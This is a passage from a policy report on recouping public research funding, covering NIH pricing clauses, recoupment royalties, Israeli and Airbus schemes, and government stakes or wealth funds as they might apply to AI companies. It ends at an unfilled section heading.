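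Love (2021), in *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH*, objected to figures of this kind two years before ITIF's comments. Opponents of price conditions had cited such figures in comments on NIST's proposed march-in rule. Love pointed out that most of the increase came from "materials" CRADAs, short agreements for supplying a compound or other research material, which the NIH began signing in 1996. In 1997 the NIH signed 121 of these and 32 standard CRADAs, the only kind that existed while the clause was in force. It had also signed 32 standard CRADAs in 1995.

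The annual figures in NIH's *Technology Transfer Statistics* allow a fairer comparison, although they do not quite match the agency's 2021 analysis.

| | 1991–1995 | 1996–2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agreements, 2021 analysis | 162 | 711 | +339% |
| All agreements, annual table | 160 | 624 | +290% |
| Standard agreements, 2021 analysis | 162 | 232 | +43% |
| Standard agreements, annual table | 160 | 201 | +26% |
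| NIH budget | $49.8 billion | $71.8 billion | +44% |

According to the annual table, the NIH signed 3.2 standard agreements for every $1 billion of its budget before the repeal and 2.8 afterwards. If the NIH's higher count of 232 is right, the rate hardly changed. This is a rough measure, because most of the budget went to outside scientists who do not sign CRADAs, but it shows no surge in joint research.

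The NIH replies that new corporate partners arrived after the repeal. That supports its case if they signed standard agreements. But a company that had long sent compounds to the NIH under a simple transfer agreement could also count as a new partner once it signed a materials CRADA.

Love calls the materials agreements a rebranding of those older transfers, which may be an overstatement. Some companies would lend a compound only under a CRADA, because it gave them a claim to any new use that NIH scientists discovered. Before the 1995 repeal, they had to accept the pricing clause to get that claim. Afterward they did not, so part of the rise in materials agreements may be a real gain for research. Estimating how large a part would require counts of the compounds companies lent under any kind of agreement before and after the repeal.

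There is a similar disagreement about the growth before the clause. The number of CRADAs grew from 4 in 1986 to 42 in 1989, then ranged from 26 to 41 a year until the repeal. An opponent can argue that the clause stopped the programme's rapid growth. A supporter can answer that a new programme could not keep doubling, and that standard agreements fell to 22 in 2006 and 23 in 2007, when there was no clause.

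### Why the counts cannot settle it

Other things discouraged companies from working with the NIH in the early 1990s. *Biotechnology, Breakthrough Drugs, and Health Care Reform* (Schacht 1994), a report for Congress, found that fewer firms were interested in working with the NIH after the pricing clause began. But it also described President Clinton's health plan, which would have created a council to review the prices of important new drugs. An index of biotechnology shares fell by about half between the end of 1992 and the end of 1994. The median time to approve a CRADA was 330 days in 1992, and one institute knew of three major drug companies that stayed away because of the delay.

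Neither side's figures include a comparison group. Other federal laboratories signed CRADAs in the same years, and of these only the Bureau of Mines included a pricing clause. If agreements at the NIH stalled while those elsewhere kept growing, that would be much better evidence that the clause was responsible. Even that comparison would miss a change in who signed, since the total would stay the same if a small firm replaced a large drug company.

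The number of agreements is also a poor guide to the number of drugs. The NIH signed 237 CRADAs from 1987 to 1994, and by April 1995 they had led to six products, three of them medicines or vaccines. At that rate, losing ten agreements a year would mean about one fewer product every four years. The loss could be larger, because many of the projects were recent and drugs take a long time to develop. A single important drug could also matter more than a hundred materials agreements.

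The testimony and the altered contracts make it likely that a vague condition deterred some companies, especially those with their own drugs and other places to test them. The annual counts do not support the claim that the clause caused joint research to collapse. They also cannot show that a clear condition, with a stated formula and an exemption for early work, would have had the same effect.

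### When companies accept a price condition

Companies have accepted firmer terms when they needed something from the government. In 1983 Bristol-Myers wanted seven more years of exclusive rights to cisplatin, a cancer drug that came out of NIH-funded university research. The government granted five, on condition that the company cut the price by 30% and provide $35 million for independent research.

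During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government put price terms into more than a dozen contracts for vaccines, treatments, tests and supplies. Pfizer's contract for the antiviral drug Paxlovid let the government claim any lower price that another large rich country obtained for the same quantity or less. Sanofi accepted a similar condition for a vaccine it was still developing. Companies could accept these terms more easily than the 1989 clause because they knew exactly what would trigger them and because the government was offering a great deal of money. But the terms protected only the government's own purchases and were not based on how much the public had contributed to the research.

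Sanders tried to give the NIH more flexibility. A 1996 bill would have restored the clause but let officials waive it, after public comment, when it would drive away a useful partner. A 1999 bill suggested letting companies compete for exclusive rights by offering the lowest price or the shortest monopoly. With bidding, officials would not have to define a reasonable price, but it works only if several companies want the same invention.

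The leading AI companies do not need research grants, so they resemble the drug companies that could walk away. The government has more leverage when it supplies something that private money cannot easily buy, such as classified data, secure test sites or quick permission to build power plants. A very large purchase contract would also give it leverage. In exchange, it could ask for a term like Pfizer's, under which public agencies pay no more for a model than its best private customer does.

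Small AI companies that depend on publicly funded computers are less able to refuse a condition, but it could hurt them more. In another of the NIH's fictitious cases, three companies accept the clause and the fourth, a small firm that relies on venture capital, loses its investors over it. One remedy is to apply the condition only after the product succeeds. Love has asked the NIH to shorten a drug's exclusive licence by a year for every $500 million of sales beyond the first $1 billion. The NIH declined, but a threshold like that would cost a startup nothing unless it became a very large business.

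## Recoupment by governments and charities

Under Love's threshold, a company would lose part of its monopoly once a drug succeeded. A funder can also ask for money at that point, which is called recoupment. The company repays the funder out of revenue from what the funding helped create, usually through a royalty. It sets its own prices, keeps its patents, and owes nothing if the project fails. Several governments and charities have collected large sums this way, but the US government has mostly declined to try.

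### How the terms work

Most recoupment contracts take one of these forms:

- A royalty until repayment. The company pays a percentage of its sales and stops once it has returned the grant, sometimes with interest.
- A royalty without limit. The company pays for as long as the product sells, or until its patent expires.
- A share above a threshold. The company pays only on the part of its yearly sales that exceeds a set amount.

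Suppose a funder gives $10 million to each of 20 companies, or $200 million in all. Fourteen fail. Five each bring out a product that sells $50 million a year for ten years, and one brings out a product that sells $2 billion a year for ten years.

| Term | From each modest product | From the huge success | From all 20 grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of sales until the company has repaid $10 million | $10 million, after almost seven years | $10 million, after two months | $60 million |
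| 1% of sales without limit | $5 million | $200 million | $225 million |
| 2% of yearly sales above $500 million | Nothing | $300 million | $300 million |

A royalty that stops at $10 million cannot recover the $200 million, because the 14 failures return nothing. Raising the limit to three times the grant would bring in only $105 million, because the modest products would stop selling before they reached it. The royalty also takes the largest share of profit from the least profitable companies. A company that keeps 10% of its sales as profit loses 30% of that profit to a 3% royalty.

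The threshold exempts modest products and raises the most money in this example, but all the income comes from one company. If each company has a one in 20 chance of a huge success, a funder with 20 grants has a 36% chance of getting nothing. A government that makes thousands of grants can bear this risk more easily than a small foundation.

### The payback rule that Congress dropped

The Bayh-Dole Act nearly included a recoupment rule. Herder (2008), in *Asking for Money Back*, reprints the clause from the 1980 Senate bill, which had two parts:

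- A university or small business that licensed its invention would pay the government 15% of its licensing income above $70,000 a year, leaving out most non-exclusive licences.
- One that sold the product itself would pay a negotiated share, at most 5%, of its sales above $1 million a year, until the government had recovered what it spent on the invention.

A university with $1,070,000 of licensing income in a year would have owed $150,000. Senator Edward Kennedy assured colleagues that recipients would return the original funding, though the draft capped repayment at that amount only for the share of sales. The House version left the terms to regulators and let agencies waive payment on many grounds, including that the recipient was a university. Representative Jack Brooks objected that the exceptions made the rule almost meaningless, because a good accountant could make the government's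 contribution look tiny beside what a company expected to spend.

Supporters pointed to the clause whenever opponents called the bill a giveaway. Both houses passed their versions by large majorities. The committee that reconciled the two bills then removed the clause, and nobody is on record as protesting.

The people involved later gave different reasons. Norman Latker, a government patent lawyer who worked on the law, said in 2003 that he and his allies had hated the clause but used it to placate opponents: "It was a political ploy." He later told Herder that the system would have been too complex to run, and that it was unfair to recover the cost of every grant from the few that led to products. Senator Bayh said in 2004 that the agencies had expected the cost of tracking royalties to exceed the income. According to the NIH, nobody could agree who would audit the payments or whether the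 money would go to the agencies or the Treasury.

The Bayh-Dole Coalition (2025), a group that defends the Act, gives another reason for dropping the clause, saying the agencies "correctly concluded" that it would deter licensing. Latker and Bayh talked mainly about paperwork, and Herder found no official record of the agencies' advice. Congress may have been right to drop the clause, but its decision is poor evidence that a royalty would have driven companies away, because nobody tried one.

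### Four blockbusters and Taxol

Senator Ron Wyden revived the idea in 2000. He wanted the public to receive at least a modest return from federally funded drugs that sold more than $500 million a year. The NIH studied the question and reported to Congress in July 2001.

NIH found 47 drugs that sold that much, and it could show conclusively that its funding had helped develop the technology in only four: Taxol, Epogen, Procrit and Neupogen. Epogen and Procrit are the same molecule under two names. Staff had to trace each drug's history by hand, because funding recipients did not have to tell the agency which products used their inventions. Four in 47 is about 9%, close to the 8% of drugs that Ouellette and Sampat later found had a patent disclosing federal money. A royalty that depends on patents would miss most of the public research that Cleary's group traced.

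The NIH also argued that taxpayers already got a high return. It cited a congressional committee's estimate that longer lives were worth $2.4 trillion a year to Americans. If NIH research deserved credit for a tenth of that, the return was 15 times the agency's yearly budget. The tenth was an assumption, and a large public benefit does not show how to divide the sales revenue. Universities and drug companies opposed any royalty, citing the reasonable pricing clause as proof that companies would leave.

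The NIH proposed better reporting and a public database, but no recoupment. Reporting is still patchy 25 years later. Some people told GAO that recipients may not know what to include when they disclose an invention. NIST published an optional sample form in March 2026.

Bristol-Myers Squibb agreed to pay the NIH a royalty of 0.5% of worldwide sales of Taxol, an unpatented cancer drug that the company sold after government trials. By 2002 it had sold about $9 billion of Taxol and paid $35 million. The NIH had spent $484 million on the research, so it recovered about 7% of its spending. Herder notes that 0.5% of $9 billion would have been $45 million. The royalty may not have covered the earliest sales. The low rate was a bigger problem than this $10 million shortfall. At 5%, the most that the 1980 Senate bill would have taken from product sales, the same sales would have brought in about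 $450 million and nearly repaid the research.

California went further than Congress. In 2004 its voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research. The campaign had promised them that the programme could pay for itself, and a campaign study predicted royalties of $537 million to $1.1 billion. The state's stem cell agency requires universities and other nonprofits to hand over 25% of their licensing income from inventions it funded, once that income passes $500,000 and after they have paid the inventors and the patent costs. The first cheque, for about $190,000, arrived more than a decade after the vote. Medical research takes a long time to earn anything, so that sum is a poor guide to the final total.

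### Half of university royalties

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a much blunter proposal in September 2025. He told Axios (*Lutnick says U.S. should take a chunk of universities' patent revenue*) that taxpayers "should get half the benefit" when they fund research that leads to a patent, and he compared the government to an investor who supplies all the money. He planned to start with a few universities and then reach a "master deal", and he predicted that the income would pay for Social Security, the federal pension system.

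American academic institutions earned about $3.6 billion in royalties in 2023, according to IPWatchdog's *Secretary Lutnick's Royalty Grab*. If the federal government took half, it would receive $1.8 billion, less than a thousandth of the $2 trillion federal deficit Lutnick complained about. The actual amount would probably be lower, because the government pays for only 55% of university research. If royalties follow the same proportion, its share would be about $1 billion a year, on federal research spending of $64.7 billion.

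The argument for giving the government some share of university patent royalties is stronger than the argument for the particular share it has claimed. Like Mazzucato, Chan and Tierney (2026) argue in *Is the government’s claim to university patent royalties a better deal* that the public should share the reward if it funds the risk. They suggest that the government could earn its share by helping universities enforce their patents, which is expensive, and by putting some of the money back into research. It could write the terms into new grants, or Congress could pass a narrow law. They think a voluntary scheme is the most practical option. But a university with a valuable patent that nobody disputes would have little reason to join, so the government might end up with a share of the weakest patents.

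Universities raise a more immediate problem. The Act requires them to share royalties with inventors and to spend what remains, after costs, on research and education. Suppose a university collects $3 million, pays inventors $1 million and spends $1.5 million on patents and staff, leaving $500,000 for research. If the government takes half of the $3 million, the university is $1 million short of covering those expenses. If it takes half of what remains, the university covers them and still has $250,000 for research. Lutnick spoke of both patent revenue and profits, so it is unclear which he meant.

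Opponents also say that the government would lose money overall. IPWatchdog's article puts the federal tax revenue from university licensing at $6 billion a year, more than three times what Lutnick's share could raise. Whether the government would lose money depends on how far the share would reduce licensing, which nobody knows. If licensing and royalties fell by the same percentage, the government would lose money once they had fallen by about 23%. Using the article's larger figure of $33 billion, which counts all the research parks and technology districts that benefit from the Act, a fall of 5% would be enough.

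Another objection is that inventions need so much private money that the public's contribution is trivial. *The Bayh-Dole Act* (Schacht, 2012) quotes an estimate from The Economist that each dollar of academic invention needs more than $10,000 of private capital to reach the market. It also cites studies that put research at about a quarter of the cost of a new product. A share based on contribution could therefore be 25% or 0.01%, so a funder would do better to negotiate a rate than calculate one.

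A threshold would address several of these complaints. Insight Into Academia's *Patent Proposal Could Undermine University Innovation, Experts Warn* reports that only four of the 605 active licences in a study of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology earned more than $1 million each. A share taken only from earnings above $1 million would not affect the other 601. But Mondaq's *Potential Impacts on Startups From the Federal Government Seeking Patent Royalties* reasonably argues that even a well-designed claim gives a startup's investors something else to check and negotiate.

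At the start of 2026, Lutnick was urging the White House to turn the idea into an executive order, according to IPWatchdog. The Association of American Universities asked Congress to reject what it called a 50% innovation tax. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the president had signed such an order or that Congress had passed a law. The pressure has continued in other forms. In October, *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* (Allen, 2026) was still arguing against proposals to manage federal research like a government venture fund.

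The Commerce Department has adopted a similar approach for computer chips. In September 2025, soon after the interview, NIST (2025) invited proposals for chip research on the condition that winners might have to give the government shares, warrants, patent licences, royalties or part of their revenue. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Opens New Funding Opportunity for Semiconductor R&D* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls this a departure from earlier chip programmes. NIST's *CHIPS Research and Development Office Broad Agency Announcement* (2026), an amended version, keeps the condition but sets no rate, so officials negotiate each deal. Projects should cost at least $10 million, and when officials rank proposals, they consider whether taxpayers will get a sufficient return. The agreements are of a flexible kind that may fall outside the Bayh-Dole Act, in which case they would not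 conflict with it.

### Israel's royalties on research grants

Israel has attached royalties to research grants for decades. Under a 1984 law, the government's chief scientist, whose office is now the Israel Innovation Authority, paid part of the cost of a company's research project, often up to half. The company owed nothing if the project failed, but if it brought the product to market, it paid roughly 3% to 5% of its sales until it had repaid the grant (in later years, with interest).

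The economist Manuel Trajtenberg published the sums in a 2002 study of the programme. In 1988 the office paid out about $120 million in grants and collected about $8 million. By 1999 it was paying out about $430 million and collecting about $140 million, or a third as much. The repayment rate was higher than a third, because the companies paying in 1999 were repaying smaller grants from earlier years. It was still well short of full repayment, as expected when failed projects repay nothing and successful ones repay little more than they received. Israel used the royalties to make further grants, which supplemented the research budget.

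The scheme also guards against companies leaving with the results. A company needs permission to transfer technology abroad and must usually make a payment, capped at about six times the grant plus interest. Manufacturing abroad can also increase what it owes. Israeli companies that list their shares in New York routinely warn investors about these rules, and a foreign buyer is likely to deduct the payment from its offer. These rules protect the government better than the rest of the scheme does, but they are also the most likely to make a startup refuse a grant.

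The economist Saul Lach studied how the grants affected Israeli manufacturers' own research spending in the early 1990s. In small companies, each extra shekel of grant led in the long run to about 11 more shekels of the company's own spending. In large companies the effect seemed to be negative, and because they received most of the money, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Lach's results suggest that grants can increase small companies' research spending even when they carry a duty to repay. The results don't show the effect of the royalty itself, because the study did not compare similar grants with and without one.

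### Launch aid for Airbus

France, Germany, Britain and Spain have lent Airbus part of the cost of developing many of its airliners. Airbus repays each of these loans, known as launch aid, through a charge on every aircraft it delivers of the model the loan funded, so the governments lose money if the model sells badly. A 1992 agreement with the United States limited such loans to a third of a model's development cost and required repayment within 17 years. American officials counted about $15 billion of launch aid over the programme's history.

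How much a government recovers depends on how well the aircraft sells. In 1984 Britain lent £250 million for the A320, which became one of the best-selling airliners ever made. The government recovered its money and later collected royalties. Germany lent €942 million for the A380. Airbus had repaid about a third of that by 2019, when it announced that it would end production after about 250 deliveries.

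Airbus has often said that since 1992 it has repaid governments 40% more than they lent it. The figure mixes repayments on older aircraft with new loans for later ones, and it does not show whether governments earned enough for the risk. In 2011 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges upheld a finding that the loans were subsidies, because Airbus paid less interest than a commercial lender would have charged. In 2019 the organization allowed the United States to retaliate with measures worth up to $7.5 billion a year. In 2020 Airbus agreed to pay more interest on its French and Spanish loans for the A350.

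In 2004, the economists Douglas Irwin and Nina Pavcnik estimated how the loans had affected the industry. Prices of wide-body aircraft rose by about 3.7% after the 1992 limits, which fits a 5% rise in the manufacturers' costs. Cheaper public money had apparently held prices down, so airlines and passengers received part of the governments' return. The repayments to the taxpayers who supplied the loans would not have included that benefit.

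### Charities that kept a royalty

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, an American charity, made the best-known deal of this kind. Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that clogs the lungs, and around 2000 few companies were interested in a market of about 30,000 American patients. The foundation paid Aurora Biosciences, a small Californian company, to search for drugs that would correct the underlying defect. Vertex Pharmaceuticals bought Aurora in 2001 and continued the work with the foundation's support, which came to about $150 million. In return, the foundation received a right to royalties on the resulting drugs.

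Regulators approved the first one, Kalydeco, in January 2012. In November 2014 the foundation sold its royalties to Royalty Pharma, an investment company, for $3.3 billion, about 22 times what it had put in. In 2020 it sold a remaining interest for another $575 million. The money made the foundation one of the richest disease charities in the world, and it has spent heavily on research for patients Vertex's drugs do not help.

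Kalydeco cost about $300,000 a year at launch. Doctors and researchers who treated the disease protested to Vertex, and critics said that the foundation, which was supposed to speak for patients, had gained from a price that most of them could never pay themselves. A charity with a royalty earns more when the price is higher, so it has a reason not to object. The problem was clearest outside the United States. Britain's health service and Vertex disagreed for more than three years over the price of a second drug, Orkambi, and most eligible patients in England went without it until late 2019.

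The foundation replied that Vertex set the prices, that the drug might not have existed without the foundation's money, and that the proceeds went back into research and care. American insurers also paid most of the bills. The royalty accounted for little of the price. Rates ranged from single digits to just above 10%, so a $300,000 drug would still have cost roughly $270,000 if the foundation had given up its whole royalty and Vertex had passed on the saving.

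That answers the claim that the royalty made the drug unaffordable, but the foundation could have required a lower price for uninsured patients or a quick agreement with foreign health services in 2000, when Aurora needed the money. Aurora might have refused, as some companies refused the NIH's pricing clause. The foundation no longer had a stake in future prices after it sold the royalty in 2014, but the amount it received still depended on the sales and prices that Royalty Pharma expected.

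The British charity LifeArc, formerly the Medical Research Council's technology transfer arm, earned a royalty for work it did in the 2000s, when it adapted a mouse antibody for the Dutch drug company Organon so that the human immune system would tolerate it. The antibody became Keytruda, one of the best-selling cancer drugs in history. By then Schering-Plough had bought Organon and Merck had bought Schering-Plough, but LifeArc kept its royalty. It sold part of the royalty for $150 million in 2016 and most of the rest to a Canadian pension fund for about $1.3 billion in 2019. British taxpayers had paid for the laboratory that did the work, but the money went to the charity, which must spend it on medical research.

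Both charities did well from early sales, though the buyers may have done better. Trikafta, a Vertex drug that helps about 90% of patients, reached the market in 2019, five years after the foundation's main sale. Royalty Pharma has since collected more than $800 million in some years, so four or five such years would cover the $3.3 billion it paid the foundation. The foundation gave up that gain for certainty, which might be a reasonable choice for a charity that had bet so much on one company.

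### Terms that would work for an AI laboratory

The schemes that collected serious money share several features, and some of them suit AI better than others.

| What made collection work | Example | In a grant to an AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Payment depends on sales or deliveries, which are easy to count | Israel, Airbus, Vertex | Works, even if the laboratory makes no profit |
| The contract identifies the product | Kalydeco, Keytruda | Works badly, because laboratories replace their models so often |
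| The duty to pay passes to whoever buys the technology | Aurora's sale to Vertex, Organon's sale | Works if the contract also covers a sale of the model or a move abroad |
| The recipient needed the money when it signed | Aurora | Works for a young laboratory, and hardly at all for a rich one |

A company that spends all its income on computing power would owe nothing under the windfall clause, but it would still owe a royalty on sales. Microsoft reportedly already has such a claim on OpenAI, for 20% of revenue until payments total $38 billion, close to three times what Microsoft invested. Like Israel's royalties, it is capped, but its rate is much higher, so an AI company will evidently accept recoupment from a funder it needs.

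Defining the product is the hardest part. Vertex's newest cystic fibrosis drug contains a slightly altered form of the molecule in Kalydeco, and Vertex and Royalty Pharma have disagreed over whether the royalty covers it. Royalty Pharma's position is that it is owed about 8% of sales, while Vertex's is about 4%. That dispute concerns one ingredient after more than a decade. In that time, an AI laboratory may train several new models from scratch, using little from the one that a grant supported. A funder should therefore ask for a small percentage of all the laboratory's AI revenue, with a clear rule on whether to count the fees that cloud companies keep when they resell its models.

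A royalty could also have given a return to a funder that could not buy shares. OpenAI had none to sell when Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million, but a nonprofit can owe a royalty, which is a debt that depends on sales. If the grant had carried a royalty of 0.1% of yearly revenue above $1 billion, the nonprofit would have owed nothing for years. If its for-profit successor took over the obligation and had $50 billion in revenue in a year, it would owe $49 million for that year, more than the whole grant. The royalty would have made Microsoft's later investment slightly less attractive, but a demand by donors for a third of the company after it succeeded would have done so far more.

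These small claims add up if every early funder has one. Fifty grants on those terms would take 5% of revenue above the threshold, enough to matter to a company with thin margins. Funders could agree to cap their combined claims and share the proceeds. Recouping money spent on published research is harder still, because a government that funded open work on neural networks has no contract with the companies that used it.

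The cystic fibrosis objection applies more strongly to a charity that funds AI safety. A royalty on sales would pay the charity more if the laboratory released its models sooner, so it might be slower to call for a delay. It could remove most of this conflict by selling the royalty early, as both medical charities did. But the price would reflect what buyers thought likely at the time, so the charity would give up most of its claim on the returns from a transformative outcome before anyone knew whether it would happen.

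## Government shareholdings and public wealth funds

A government has less reason than a charity to sell its claim early, because it can wait decades for its money, and shares let it gain from every rise in a company's value. The US government has recently become an active shareholder. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the Trump administration holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies. In 2026 OpenAI discussed having the government take a stake in it too.

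### What a share adds to a tax or a royalty

Suppose an AI company has sales of $50 billion a year, spends all of it on computing power and staff, and rises in value from $500 billion to $1.5 trillion over five years without issuing new shares.

| Public claim | What the public gets over the five years |
|---|---|
| 21% tax on profits | Nothing, because the company reports no profit |
| Royalty of 1% of sales | $2.5 billion in cash |
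| 5% of the shares | A gain of $50 billion, but no cash until the company pays a dividend or the government sells |

Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, so a government that owns shares gains before the company makes those profits. It also loses if investors come to expect less. If the company's value had fallen to $100 billion, the royalty would still have raised $2.5 billion, but the government's stake would have fallen from $25 billion to $5 billion.

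Shares can also carry votes. Officials can negotiate for shares in exchange for a grant, a contract or a permit, whereas only a legislature can impose a tax, so a stake is quicker to obtain and easier to abuse.

The financial difference between owning shares in a company and taxing its profits shrinks once the company is steadily profitable. The US government already takes 21% of profits in tax. A 5% shareholder owns 5% of the remaining 79%, or about 4% of the profit before tax, so the stake is worth about as much as raising the tax rate from 21% to 25%. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) quotes Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, as responding, "JUST. TAX. THEM." That is a good answer for Google, but it would raise nothing yet from OpenAI, whose internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, according to Lichtenberg.

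### The loans to Tesla and Solyndra

The US Energy Department learned that lenders miss out on the gains when a company succeeds. In September 2009 it guaranteed a $535 million federal loan to Solyndra, a California solar panel maker. In January 2010 it lent $465 million to Tesla, which had sold about a thousand electric cars by then.

Solyndra went bankrupt in September 2011, after the price of rival panels collapsed. It had drawn about $528 million, and the government recovered almost none of it. Tesla repaid its loan with interest in May 2013, nine years early.

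The department held warrants to buy about 3.1 million Tesla shares at roughly $7.50 each. On the day Tesla repaid its loan, the shares traded at about $87, which would have made the warrants worth nearly $250 million. But the department could not exercise them before December 2018, and then only in proportion to what Tesla still owed, so full repayment made them worthless. If the department had kept all the warrants and exercised them on their final date, in December 2023, it would have owned shares worth nearly $12 billion, about 22 times the Solyndra loss.

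Mazzucato has often cited the two loans to argue that taxpayers pay for the failures and get nothing from the successes. The warrant terms support that argument, since the government would have received shares only if Tesla had been slow to repay its loan. Tesla was in a weak position to refuse terms more favorable to the government. In May 2009 the German carmaker Daimler had bought almost 10% of the company for about $50 million. Five years later it sold its last 4% for $780 million.

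One defence of the department is that lending is a different business, in which interest from many borrowers covers the few who fail. By late 2014 its loan programmes had collected about $810 million in interest and lost about $780 million, which is close to breaking even before counting the government's own borrowing costs.

### Intel and the chip sales to China

In August 2025 the Commerce Department took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel by converting grants under the 2022 CHIPS Act into shares at $20.47 each, Tom's Hardware reported. The market price that day was $24.80. The shares cost $8.9 billion, which the government had already awarded to Intel for factories and secure military chips.

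Both sides gave something up:

- Intel got the cash without having to reach the building milestones in its original grant, and the government dropped its right to claw back earlier payments or share in unexpectedly high profits.
- The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.
- The government also received a five-year warrant for another 5% of the company at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factory business.

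Axios reported in July 2026 that Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400%, which would make the government's stake worth more than $40 billion. Chip stocks in general had also risen, and one success is weak evidence of whether officials choose investments well. But if the government had made the same grants without taking shares, taxpayers would have received none of that gain, as happened with Tesla.

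Citizens may not notice the income from government shares in AI companies. Income from federal shareholdings goes back to the government with no defined use (Fortune, 2026), and no rule would direct the income from AI shares to people who lose work because of AI.

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in exchange for export licences. The payment works like a royalty, but it buys permission to export instead of repaying a grant. A 2018 export control law bars the government from charging fees for licence applications, and the Constitution bars taxes on exports. Weeks after the deal, Nvidia said the government had published no rule to put it into effect. In December 2025 Trump announced a 25% government share of revenue from a more powerful Nvidia chip, and in January 2026 the administration turned it into a tariff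 on chips that enter the United States on their way abroad, which gave it a firmer basis in law.

The deal also gave the government a reason to approve sales that it had previously blocked on security grounds. A government that owns part of an AI company could be similarly tempted to approve the company's models when it decides whether they are safe to release.

### The talks on a stake in OpenAI

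Altman first suggested a government stake to the administration in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The idea became public in June 2026. On June 5, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5%. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026) valued that stake at about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported a range of 1% to 5% and said the shares would be donated.

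A donation of new shares slightly dilutes every existing shareholder. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a little over a fifth of the company, would supply about $9 billion of the $42.6 billion. Part of the gift to the public would therefore come from a charity that already has to serve the public.

OpenAI wanted other American AI companies to give similar stakes to the same vehicle. It was unclear whether they would agree, according to the Reuters account in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), and Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was not taking part. Anthropic's refusal would matter because 5% of the company was worth about $48 billion, as SiliconANGLE (2026) calculated in July, and would be worth $75 billion at its listing value of $1.5 trillion.

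A person familiar with the talks described them to Axios as very preliminary, and both Axios and The American Bazaar wrote that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of an agreement.

### Proposals for a public wealth fund

A public wealth fund is a publicly owned investment fund whose income goes to the state or directly to citizens. OpenAI proposed one in an April 2026 policy paper to give "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth (quoted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). The fund would buy diversified, long-term assets, including shares in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. The paper does not specify who would finance the fund. On its page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls the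 ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

The plans in circulation differ most on how the fund would get its shares.

| Plan | Who contributes | How much |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy paper | Left to policymakers and AI companies | Not stated |
| The 2026 stake talks | OpenAI, and other AI companies if they agree | Up to 5%, once |
| Altman's earlier idea of a levy | Companies above a set valuation | 2.5% of market value every year, in shares |
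| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill | Companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales | 50%, once, in shares |

Altman's levy would eventually take the most, though it looks the mildest. Each payment takes 2.5% of private shareholders' remaining stake, so if the fund kept all its shares, it would own 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27, and the levy would continue. The gradual pace gives investors time to adjust, and the levy would also apply to companies that do not exist yet.

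The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced on June 18, 2026, would immediately take half the shares of the AI companies it covers. A summary of the Act estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list drawn up by Congress, and they would vote the shares. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, enough at first to give everyone in America more than $1,000. Companies that moved abroad would still be covered if they were managed from the United States or kept mostly the same owners.

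The bill has problems that its summary does not address. A startup with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, but at $200 million it would owe half the company, so many would stop growing just below $200 million. Most AI companies pay no dividends, so to pay out 5% a year, the fund would have to sell 5% of its shares every year. After a decade, its half of each company would be down to about 30%. Sanders wants the fund to have votes and make payments, but each year's payment would reduce its votes. If share prices fell, the fund would bear half of the loss and payments to citizens would shrink, although the summary says "the companies would bear the losses" and the government would have paid nothing for the shares.

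Altman asked to meet Sanders in June. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman supported public ownership but not 50%, and that the two did not agree on the senator's main points. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Columbia Gorge News cites analysts who expected the bill to handicap American companies and drive them offshore.

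Some plans would give people assets directly instead of creating a public fund. One version of the OpenAI proposal would put shares into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. Axios reports that Anthropic has supported what it calls "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI.

### How Alaska pays its dividend

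The model in OpenAI's talks was the Alaska Permanent Fund. In 1976, shortly before oil began to flow from the state's north coast, Alaskans amended their constitution to create the fund and put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into it. The legislature may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Since 1982 the state has paid an equal yearly dividend to everyone, regardless of age or wealth, who has lived there for a full calendar year and intends to stay.

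The Alaska Permanent Fund holds over $89 billion and paid each Alaskan $1,000 in 2025, according to the summary of Sanders's bill. For many years a formula based on the fund's average income set the dividend. Then oil revenue fell, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. The state supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature must approve each dividend like any other spending. The dividend now competes with schools and roads for the same yearly withdrawal from the fund and gets less than a quarter of it. An AI fund would face the same pressure whenever Congress was short of money.

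People often worry that payments like Alaska's dividend discourage work. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this by comparing Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had followed Alaska's before the dividend began in 1982. Through 2014, the share of Alaskans with a job was about the same as in the comparison group, but the share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people cut their hours, while spending from the dividend created jobs for others. Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn compared people with different amounts of dividend income and found a modest reduction in hours.

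These results are reassuring about a payment of one or two thousand dollars a year. They are much weaker evidence about an income that people could live on, which some advocates of AI dividends want.

### What 5% would pay each American

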